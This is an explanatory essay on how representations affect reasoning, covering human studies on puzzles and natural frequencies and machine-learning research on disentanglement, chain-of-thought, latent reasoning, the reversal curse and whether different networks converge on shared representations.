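When students had to memorise the rules, adding a fourth rule didn't slow them down, and they made 1.8 times as many moves as necessary, compared with 2.7 times with three rules. This fits Waszek's idea that having fewer options shortens a search. But when the objects enforced the rules, the fourth rule made the puzzle slower to solve. Zhang and Norman suggest that students whose memory was taken up by the rules made whatever moves the rules allowed, while those with memory free to plan found planning harder under four rules. If so, how much a restriction helps depends on how much the reader can already do.

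Moving information into the objects doesn't always help. In another experiment, 36 people solved versions in which the order of priority depended on position, size or colour. They did best with position. They did about as well with colour as with size, even though they could see which of two things was larger but had to memorise that red came before green and green before yellow. This is presumably because three colours are easy to learn.

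### Percentages and counts

A well-known example of equivalent forms that help people to different degrees comes from medical testing. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but is also positive for 9.6% of women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

With percentages, we first find the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, then the share who don't have cancer and test positive:

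0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008

(1 − 0.01) × 0.096 ≈ 0.095

The answer is the first share divided by the total:

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

Most people expect a much higher figure. The physician David Eddy reported in 1982 that most doctors he asked about a case like this said about 75%.

Now imagine 1,000 women. Ten of them have cancer, and eight of these test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* sets out these counts, in a table like this one:

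| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%. The counts already include the subtraction and both multiplications, because 8 is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 and 95 is roughly 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.096. Readers only have to add 8 and 95 and divide 8 by the sum. They can ignore the totals of 10 women with cancer and 990 without it, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is.

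Counts of this kind are called natural frequencies. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, students worked on 15 such problems and reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. A correct answer required both the right number and notes that showed a valid method.

Later studies found similar gains among people with medical training. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that doctors answered correctly 46% of the time when given counts and 10% of the time when given percentages. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) gave medical students harder problems, with several tests or several possible diseases. Counts raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points.

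These results are at the high end of what studies have found. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles and estimated that 24% of people solve such problems when given counts, compared with 4% when given percentages. About three quarters of people therefore still fail with counts.

Wording seems to matter a great deal. In seven experiments published in 2024, with nearly 5,000 adults, counts helped people more than percentages only when the researchers also improved the wording. The improved wording made clear which group each number described and hinted at the arithmetic required. Some earlier comparisons may therefore have mixed the effect of counts with the effect of clearer sentences.

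Researchers who examined the mistakes of people given counts found that many had converted the counts back into percentages, then struggled with the same calculation as people given percentages. This is likely because schools teach people to handle such questions with percentages, so familiarity can lead people to abandon the better form.

### Tuned minds or visible subsets

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that counts help because they leave less to calculate and because human minds adapted to information that arrives as a series of events. Someone who keeps meeting sick and healthy people can remember how many of each had a symptom, but can't observe a percentage directly. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made a similar argument from evolution.

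Their opponents think counts help by showing how one group is part of another. The eight women with cancer and a positive test are visibly part of the 103 who test positive, but "80%" and "9.6%" don't show that they are percentages of different groups. According to this nested-sets account, any form that makes the groups clear should work, including one without counts. According to a short history of the research in Navarrete and Mandel's collection *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had noticed the advantage of counts before either side did.

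One way to separate the accounts is to use counts that don't nest. For example, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 women without cancer test positive. These are whole numbers of people, but each describes a different thousand, so the reader has to do the same multiplications as before. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found in 2000 that counts didn't generally help unless they made it easier to picture one group inside another. This rules out the idea that any count will help, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had never claimed that, since people who learn from experience don't meet a separate thousand for each fact.

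The opposite experiment uses nested groups without counting people. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez (2001) described a single person's chances. In our example, a woman would have 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and the test would be positive in 8 of those 10. People did about as well with chances as with counts. Hoffrage, Gigerenzer and their colleagues replied that such chances are just counts under another name. The arithmetic is identical, but if any nested set of whole numbers qualifies as a natural frequency, the two accounts make almost the same predictions, and the claim about evolution adds little.

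Steven Sloman and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem by keeping the probabilities and rewording the question to make the groups clear. About half of people answered the reworded question correctly, roughly as many as with counts, compared with about a fifth for the ordinary wording. McDowell and Jacobs also found that diagrams and shorter problem statements improved results with both percentages and counts.

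A 2008 study found something similar for a different mistake. People often judge that someone is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Phrasing the question in terms of either chances or counts could reduce the error, and the effect of counts depended on whether the question specified a group to count within.

These results favour the nested-sets account of what makes a form easier. They don't rule out the evolutionary account, because minds could have adapted to counts and still benefit from any form that shows the same groups. But a lifetime of counting things would also explain why people do well with counts, and these experiments can't separate that explanation from the evolutionary one.

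### How much each explanation accounts for

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tested shorter versions of their problems, which help separate the effect of arithmetic. The short percentage version gives the share of women who have cancer and test positive (0.8%) and the share of women who test positive (10.3%), so the reader only has to divide.

| Version | What the reader has to do | Correct |
|---|---|---|
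| Percentages | Subtract, multiply twice, add, divide | 16% |
| Short percentages | Divide | 28% |
| Counts | Add, divide | 46% |
| Short counts | Divide | 50% |

Removing all the arithmetic except the division raised the score with percentages by 12 points. Switching to short counts, which leave the same division, raised it by another 22, so less arithmetic accounts for about a third of the total gain in this experiment. People even did better with ordinary counts than with short percentages, although the counts required more arithmetic. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from seeing which group is part of which, because Sloman and colleagues got a gain of similar size from wording alone. The split is only approximate, since the two studies used different problems.

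The short counts also leave out numbers that the reader doesn't need, but they improved results by only 4 points over the ordinary counts, so distraction seems to matter little in these problems. It probably matters more when people have to search, as in the mazes where they mostly ignored obstacles that didn't affect the route, or when Zhang and Norman's fourth rule cut the number of wasted moves.

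Memory load accounts for the largest differences in difficulty between versions of the Tower of Hanoi. Every version has the same arrangements to search, and checking each move takes only slightly longer in the harder ones, but the extra memory load determines whether people can plan. Familiarity helps mainly by reducing this load, since people can picture a disk moving more easily than a globe changing size. It helped geometers differently, by letting them reuse methods they already knew. With percentages and counts, the familiar method is often the worse one.

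## Whether explicit structure and written-out steps help learning systems

People do better with representations that leave them less to remember. Neural networks have different limits, so experiments on people can't settle which representations help networks. Researchers have tried to make a network's information more explicit by separating unrelated features in what it learns and by having it write out intermediate steps.

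### Separate components for separate factors

A disentangled representation uses separate components to track separate factors of variation in the data. Suppose a set of pictures shows one shape that varies only in size and brightness. In a disentangled representation, one number depends only on size and another only on brightness. In an entangled one, both numbers change whenever either factor does. Both representations can carry the same information, but a program that needs only the size can read it from a single number in the disentangled one.

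Researchers hoped that networks could discover such factors from unlabelled pictures. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general without built-in assumptions about the method and the data. The idea of the proof fits the example above. Let size s and brightness b vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and define

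u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

Like s and b, u and v vary independently and follow the same bell curve. The size is (u + v)/√2 and the brightness is (u − v)/√2, so u and v describe every picture as well as s and b do. A program given only the pictures has no evidence about which pair to separate.

The same researchers trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods. The random starting weights and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and disentangled features didn't seem to help models trained on them learn from fewer examples.

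Sjoerd van Steenkiste and colleagues did find that benefit, also in 2019. They used puzzles like those in some intelligence tests, where a grid of pictures follows hidden rules and the solver must choose the missing picture. Networks that started from more disentangled features learned the puzzles faster and from fewer examples. The tasks may explain the difference. A rule such as "the size stays the same along each row" concerns only one factor, whereas Locatello's later programs only had to report the factors.

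In 2021, Milton Montero and colleagues tested whether a network with separate components for shape and position could handle a shape in a position where it had never appeared in the training pictures. The networks succeeded when only a few combinations were missing from training, but failed when a shape had never appeared in a whole range of positions, however well they separated shape from position.

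*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the evidence on new combinations as still "mixed or limited". The paper derives what must be true of a vision model's features if the model does handle new combinations. Roughly, the representation of a red square should be a sum of one part for "red" and one for "square", and changes in colour should be at right angles to changes in shape. This is a weaker requirement than full disentanglement, because no single component has to track colour. It also avoids Locatello's problem, because switching from s and b to u and v is only a rotation, which preserves right angles.

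Partial separation can still help. *FlowComposer* (2026) studies systems that must recognise, for example, a wet cat after seeing wet dogs and dry cats. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects clearly lowered scores on every dataset. Even with it, the attribute features still predicted the object far better than chance, and on some datasets stronger separation also removed useful information.

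### Fractured and entangled features

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised features even when a network's answers are perfect. They call a representation fractured if the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one piece of knowledge, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

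Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A separate small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. One picture shows everything such a network can do, and each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, so researchers can inspect the whole computation.

Kumar and colleagues took a bred network that draws a skull and used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, to teach a second network to draw the same skull. The second network had the same layout but random starting weights. The two skulls look identical, but the networks differ inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network,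 nothing is symmetric until the last layer, and changing any weight distorts the skull meaninglessly.

A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model, so Kumar and colleagues also looked for signs of fracture in larger systems. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that good answers don't prove the fracture has gone, since the skull network also produced the right output from a fractured representation. That is fair, but it also means that answers alone can hardly refute their hypothesis.

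They gave a newer model, GPT-4o, the same task with numbers and with words. It could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list without changing the others, but it failed in all three tries with the words of a sentence. Each time it also changed the second word, "am", after replacing "I" with "you" or "we". This may be a sign of a strong habit of writing grammatical sentences, which a list of numbers doesn't trigger, more than of separate procedures for numbers and words.

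Nick Cammarata suggested in 2026 that the representations in neural networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Even if he is right, those representations could still be fractured, meaning that a network has several understandable mechanisms that each do the same job in a different context.

Ordinary training can find well-organised features under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different depths on the Picbreeder pictures and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others. They then changed each remaining weight slightly and counted how often the picture still showed its subject, as judged by another AI model. The score peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture, and fell quickly with more or fewer layers. Networks reduced to the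 same final size by three standard ways of removing connections scored zero. The measure is imperfect because a weight that hardly affects the picture also counts as a success.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that organisation matters. In this work, a second network learns to compress the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Training penalises the main network when the reconstruction is poor, which favours regular patterns of activity because they are easier to compress. The penalty contains no rules about the subject, so Sutton's warning against building in human knowledge need not apply to it.

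The penalty was tested on division modulo 97, where 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new problems, a delay called grokking. In one typical run, the network fitted its examples within 1,000 training steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new problems. With the best version of the penalty, the median run needed about a twelfth of the steps. This count excludes the work of training the second network, and modular division is an unusually regular subject with fewer than 10,000 possible questions. The penalty also made networks for a Picbreeder butterfly look better organised, but that comparison was made by eye.

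### Why writing down steps extends what a network can do

A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which is a word or part of one. Each layer can combine information from anywhere in the text but can use only what earlier layers have worked out. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, the model can carry out before it produces the next token, however long the text is.

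A ball is under one of five cups in a row, and there is a list of 1,000 instructions that each rearrange all five cups. The task is to work out where the ball ends up.

1. Following the ball takes 1,000 steps, and each depends on the one before.
2. A network can shorten this by merging neighbouring instructions. The first round turns 1,000 rearrangements into 500, the next turns those into 250, and ten rounds are enough.
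3. Doubling the list adds one more round. Since the list can grow forever and the number of layers can't, a long enough list defeats this method. Complexity theorists expect that no other method would do better with a fixed number of layers, though nobody has proved it.
4. If the network writes down the ball's position after each instruction, each new token depends only on the last position and the next instruction. That takes a few layers, and the network gets a fresh pass through all its layers for every token.

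William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, with enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, though training may not find the right weights. By the same argument, writing out steps should help much less when a problem has few steps that depend on each other.

### The same sum in several formats

The order in which a system writes its answer also matters. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained small networks to add, using the same sums in different formats. In the plain format, an example might read 128 + 367 = 495. The network writes the 4 first, but that digit depends on whether the tens carry, which can depend on whether the ones do. If the network writes the answer backwards, as 594, each digit depends only on two digits of the question and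 the carry from the previous step.

The networks learned to add from far fewer examples when the digits of the answers were written in reverse order. Two other formats also included intermediate results such as the carries. The more detailed one needed even fewer examples, though each example was much longer. The formats are informationally equivalent, so the benefit comes from how the network reads and writes. Large models now add such numbers reliably in the ordinary order, so at that scale the reversal is no longer needed, though the reason it helped still applies.

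### How much written reasoning adds

Researchers usually measure the benefit of written reasoning, often called chain-of-thought, by comparing a model's accuracy with and without it. This comparison is unreliable if the model writes out its reasoning when it isn't supposed to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show how often that happens in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They either asked models for only the final answer, or forced a direct answer by writing the first words of the answer for the model and cutting it off after at most 16 more tokens.

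Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, gained 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought on competition mathematics compared with being asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points compared with being forced to give only the answer. Even with its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. For about one in five pairs of open models, the choice of comparison reversed which model seemed to gain more.

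The forced comparison is closer to the situation in the argument about layers, because it leaves the network only a few passes. However, starting a model's reply for it can disturb its answers, as happened with one model. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, chain-of-thought added a median of only 0.7 points. This fits the argument, because such questions usually involve few dependent steps.

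A gain in accuracy doesn't show that each written step contributes to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often individual steps were necessary in 16 leading models. The figure was under 18% for general-purpose models, but 88% on school mathematics for o4-mini, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing. Because of the low figures, a reader can't assume that a model's written steps explain its answer. They don't prove that writing is useless, because a model may be able to do an easy problem without it, or a later step may repeat an earlier one.

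### Reasoning that stays in hidden states

Writing out reasoning steps is slow because the model produces one token at a time. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 71 seconds per competition mathematics question in its reasoning mode. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the intermediate results in the network's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this implicit reasoning because only the answer appears as text.

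In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) add 150 blank positions after the question and run the whole network over them six times, feeding each result into the next run. Looping makes the network deeper without adding weights. During training, each blank position has to predict one token of a correct written solution, but the model writes none of those tokens when it answers a question.

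The table gives the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The earlier method also reasons in hidden states, but produces them one after another.

| Model | No reasoning | Earlier hidden-state method | Looped hidden states | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 19.1% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 28.8% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
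| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 38.3% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

For the largest model, the looped method cut the reasoning time per question from 339 to 133 milliseconds when the written steps were short expressions. When the steps were full sentences, the written version took 964 milliseconds and the looped version 141, and both were about 68% accurate. Replacing sentences with expressions therefore made the written version nearly three times as fast and slightly more accurate, without any hidden reasoning.

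Accuracy rose from 14.6% with two loops to 52.6% with four and 70.0% with six, with a separate model trained for each. Adding blank positions beyond a moderate number made little difference, as expected if the problems need depth more than space. But 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, and the models trained on 385,000 similar problems. The results are therefore weak evidence about problems that need hundreds of steps, where written reasoning can simply continue.

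Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, train one network to compress written solutions into short codes. The main model then learns to produce such a code for a new question by refining random noise over 20 rounds, and it answers from that code. The paper reports 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time.

Ouali and colleagues also found that a code that preserves more of the written solution can lead to fewer correct answers. Increasing the code from 8 slots to 32 raised the share of written solutions a decoder could reproduce exactly from 96.8% to 99.4%, but lowered the share of questions the main model answered correctly from 47.1% to 25.4%. They explain that the model has to generate every extra detail in the code from the question alone. This supports the view that a good representation leaves out what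 the problem doesn't need.

Models answered 40.9% of questions correctly with codes made from solutions written in sentences, and 48.6% with codes made from the same solutions written in symbols. The best result, 50.7%, came from encoding the symbols and training the decoder to reproduce both versions.

Hidden-state reasoning has also spread beyond mathematics. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender system in which 10 hidden tokens replace about 2,840 written ones, with recommendations of similar quality. Hidden-state reasoning can also complement written steps. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that combining written steps with one extra loop improved a coding model by more than the sum of their separate gains.

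When hidden positions replace written-out steps, people mainly lose a record they can read. Fan and colleagues recovered part of it by reading out the hidden positions, which gave the correct token of the reference solution 70.9% of the time. Their method trains the positions to predict those tokens, so methods that don't may leave less to read.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The order in which a fact is written also affects how models can use it after learning it. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" may fail on "B is A". According to their abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The Reversal Curse*, GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time. It correctly answered the reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", 33% of the time.

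Elga and Rayo's Jack has the same trouble. He can give the apartment number for Beatrice Ogden, but not the name for 23-H.

A fair test needs a reverse question that the original fact answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names isn't always valid. If Mary is Tom's mother, Tom is Mary's child, but she may have other children. Questions about celebrities add another difficulty because the reverse question starts from the more obscure name.

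The usual explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so a sentence that runs from A to B gives it practice in producing B after A but not A after B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with a small invented world of 1,000 names and 20 relations. The training data included nearly every fact in both directions, which should have taught the models that the relations can be reversed. On 200 facts that appeared in only one direction, ordinary training still produced almost no correct reversals.

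Models did much better when they were trained to fill in hidden parts of each sentence. In the invented world they reversed nearly every fact, while on made-up celebrities they got 45% or 86%, depending on the type of model. If training never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for, success fell to zero. The researchers then compared the network's activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found the two far apart. They think the network had stored them as two separate entries.

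Other remedies change the training data or the form of the features. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the data and raised a one-billion-weight model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50%. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, blame inconsistent and entangled representations of the same concept. They avoided the curse without special data by using a different model design, and adding memory layers that support disentangled concepts improved the results further. This is one of the clearer cases where better-separated features help a language model.

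In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that they could recite a person's details almost perfectly. The same models struggled to say whether a birth month was odd or even, or which of two people had the higher value on some attribute, unless they wrote down the facts first, both in training and when answering. To compare two birthdays, a network has to look up both dates and then compare them. Once the dates are written down, only the comparison is left. The models almost always failed to identify a person from their details, and writing didn't help, because the name was what they had to recall.

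In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this remains in larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each, including direct, reversed and multiple-choice versions. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it in its original passage, and as known only if the model answered two direct and two reversed questions.

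GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without written or hidden reasoning first. They also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, so scale has not removed the reversal curse. Since Coda-Forno and colleagues found that ordinary training doesn't teach reversal, a large model can probably answer a reversed question mainly when its training data stated the fact in both directions. This would explain why recall fails especially often for rare facts and reversed questions.

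Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, presumably because a model can check each option in the direction it learned. Checking candidates this way may also explain why reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. A model that can think of a few likely names can test each one.

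## Whether one representation can serve many tasks

A language model that has learned a fact in one direction may answer questions asked in that direction but fail when they are reversed. Writing numbers as prime factors makes multiplication easy but addition hard. People would still like one representation that works well for many tasks, because designing and learning a new one for each task takes effort. Whether such a representation can exist depends on the limits of whoever or whatever uses it and on which tasks it must serve.

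### What an ideal reasoner would choose

Suppose half the parts a factory makes are faulty, and the inspectors can use one of three tests:

- Test A flags 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones.
- Test B runs test A, then reverses the result at random one time in five. It flags 74% of faulty parts and 26% of sound ones.
- Test C flags 60% of faulty parts and never flags a sound one.

Anyone with A's results could produce B's by adding noise, without looking at the parts again, so nobody has a reason to prefer B to A. B is therefore a garbling of A, which the lecture notes *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem* (2026) describe as blurring the original information.

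A theorem from the early 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell states that one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. A garbling can't be better, since a reasoner with the original can always garble it themselves. More surprisingly, if the second signal is not a garbling of the first, it is more useful for some decision.

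Neither A nor C is a garbling of the other. A part that C flags is certainly faulty, and adding noise to A can't give that certainty. A flags a tenth of the sound parts and C passes all of them, so inspectors imitating A with C would have to flag a tenth of the parts that C passes. They would then catch at most 64% of the faulty parts, whereas A catches 90%.

Tests A and C are each better for some decisions. Suppose shipping a faulty part costs 1. If scrapping a sound part also costs 1, following A costs 0.1 per part on average and following C costs 0.2. If scrapping a sound part costs 20, following A costs 1.05, while following C still costs 0.2 and shipping everything without testing costs 0.5. A carries more information about the fault (about 0.53 bits compared with 0.40), so the inspectors can't choose the better test for each decision by comparing bits.

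*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, such as faulty and sound, signals can be compared using only the rates of the two kinds of error, here scrapping sound parts and shipping faulty ones. Inspectors who won't scrap any sound parts ship 40% of faulty parts with C and all of them with A. If they accept scrapping 10% of sound parts, they ship 36% of faulty parts with C and 10% with A.

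When two representations are informationally equivalent, each can be rebuilt from the other, so a reasoner with no computational limits would do equally well with either on any decision. It would do as well with a number written in Roman numerals or encrypted in a breakable code as with the same number in decimal. Any ranking of equivalent representations must therefore specify a limit, such as time, memory or the number of training examples.

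A representation that leaves something out is also a garbling of the original, so an ideal reasoner never gains from an omission. In all of Waszek's and Amarel's examples of helpful omissions, the reasoner has to search.

### Counting every possible task

Readers with limited abilities benefit more from some representations than from others, and one representation might be best on average over all tasks. Several well-known arguments suggest that none is, but they depend on giving every possibility equal weight.

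The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. In one version, an object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. This evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the second claim implies that emeralds first examined in 2050 or later are blue.

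"Grue" means green if examined before 2050 and blue otherwise, and "bleen" swaps the colours. The date in these definitions is not a reason to reject them, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. Anyone who knows when each object was examined can translate between the two vocabularies, but the simplest prediction is different in each. Goodman's puzzle assumes that only the logical form of the evidence counts. His solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions, which relies on the words' history rather than on logical form alone.

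Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from the 1960s, supports a similar point about how alike things are. If every possible group drawn from two swans and an ugly duckling defines a property that only its members have, there are eight properties, including one that no bird has. The swans share two of them, being one of the three birds and being one of the two swans. The first swan and the duckling also share two. By this count, the swans are no more alike than a swan and the duckling.

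One objection is that nobody cares about the property "is the first swan or the duckling". Watanabe would have agreed, since he concluded that things can resemble each other only if some properties matter more than others. A representation that has a component for whiteness, but none for being the first swan or the duckling, already gives whiteness more weight.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert developed no-free-lunch theorems for learning. Suppose a program has to label eight items "yes" or "no" and has seen the right labels for five. The other three can be labelled in eight ways, and each item is "yes" in four of them. If all eight ways are equally likely, every method gets half of the unseen labels right on average. A representation combined with a simple learner is one such method, so no representation helps on average. This result assumes that every possible labelling is equally likely and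 that methods are scored only on items they haven't seen.

Real tasks are far from a uniform sample of all possible tasks. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible pictures made of 100 black or white squares, and 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ possible tasks that sort them into two groups. Descriptions of up to a million characters could specify only about 2 to the power of 8,000,000 of these tasks. Nearly all the rest sort the pictures by arbitrary lists that nobody could write down or would have a use for.

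These results leave open whether a general representation is possible for the tasks people have, but they show that its success would depend on regularities in the world or in people's interests, which logic alone can't supply.

### Summaries that answer many questions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the world has such regularities. In *What is Abstraction?*, he treats an abstraction as a summary that keeps only the information relevant to a set of questions. A full description of a litre of air would need a position and a velocity for each of its about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. But the number of molecules, the temperature and the volume are enough to predict the pressure and many other large-scale measurements.

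Wentworth points out that this definition excludes nothing, because any summary is a perfect abstraction for the questions it happens to answer. An abstraction is natural only if a large set of questions all need roughly the same information. Wentworth regards naturalness as a property of the thing described rather than of the person describing it.

A commenter on the essay imagined two friends who want as many DNA strings as possible whose hash, a number a program computes by scrambling the string, is prime. They would have good reason to use a word for such strings. Wentworth agreed that this was technically true but thought it mattered less than it seemed. Writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with a very wide range of goals, far more than its hash does.

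This is a good reply if we already know which goals to count. If every possible goal counted equally, only the hash would matter for just as many of them, in the same way that the swan and the duckling share as many properties as the two swans. The claim is more convincing as a prediction that people, animals and machines tend to need the same few facts about gases, DNA or streets to reach their goals.

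Another commenter asked whether a summary would still be an abstraction if someone encrypted it using the answer to a very hard problem as the key. Wentworth replied that the essay effectively assumes unlimited computing power. So even if natural abstractions exist, they determine which facts a general representation should keep, but not how to write them down.

### Whether different networks reach the same representation

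If some representations suit many tasks, networks trained separately may arrive at similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues argue, in part, that a network trained on more tasks has fewer representations to choose from. Any representation good enough for ten tasks is good enough for five of them, but one good enough for those five may fail on the rest. This is correct, but the representations that remain may not resemble each other. If one of them works, so does any reversible scrambling of it, as long as whatever uses it can undo the scrambling. They therefore also rely on networks' tendency to find simple solutions, which would rule out most scrambled versions.

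Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Their proof covers learners that make two things more similar the more often they occur together relative to chance. If cups and saucers appear together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log₂ 4 = 2, plus a constant. In that world, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences, so a vision model and a language model that learn this way would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the real world isn't like this, since a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw.

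"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests whether models' representations become more alike as the models improve. One test used captioned images from Wikipedia. It compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and the score was the average fraction of items on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The paper also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

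Later tests have given conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more images. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. A small collection may have no close match for a photograph of a car, so both models match it to something vaguely related. In a large collection, the vision model may match it to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same model of car.

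Comparing ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than comparing ten out of 1,024, so some of the fall in agreement is to be expected. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, agreement stayed roughly constant. But vision models still agreed strongly with each other on the strict test, as did language models. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that, contrary to the original trend, recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests didn't agree more with vision models.

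Studies from 2025 had already found limits to the agreement between models' representations, which depended on how similar the two kinds of data were and how much information they shared. Models trained only on three-dimensional shapes agreed less with other models unless researchers first selected the right part of their activity.

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. They often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. Wider networks also get higher scores by chance on some measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of items many times and counting only agreement beyond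 what the shuffled pairs typically produced. After this correction, the increase in agreement with model size largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole layout of the data, but remained for measures based on shared neighbours.

They concluded that networks converge only on local relations, meaning which items are close to which. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think the important difference is between relations and distances. They joined all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This agreement also increased with model size, but it weakened when they required the distances to match as well.

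Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both results. They found that about 88% of the links the trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbour measure. The correction itself can also make a trend disappear when it is applied to the best score over all layers. For one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead. It is therefore still open whether whole layouts converge.

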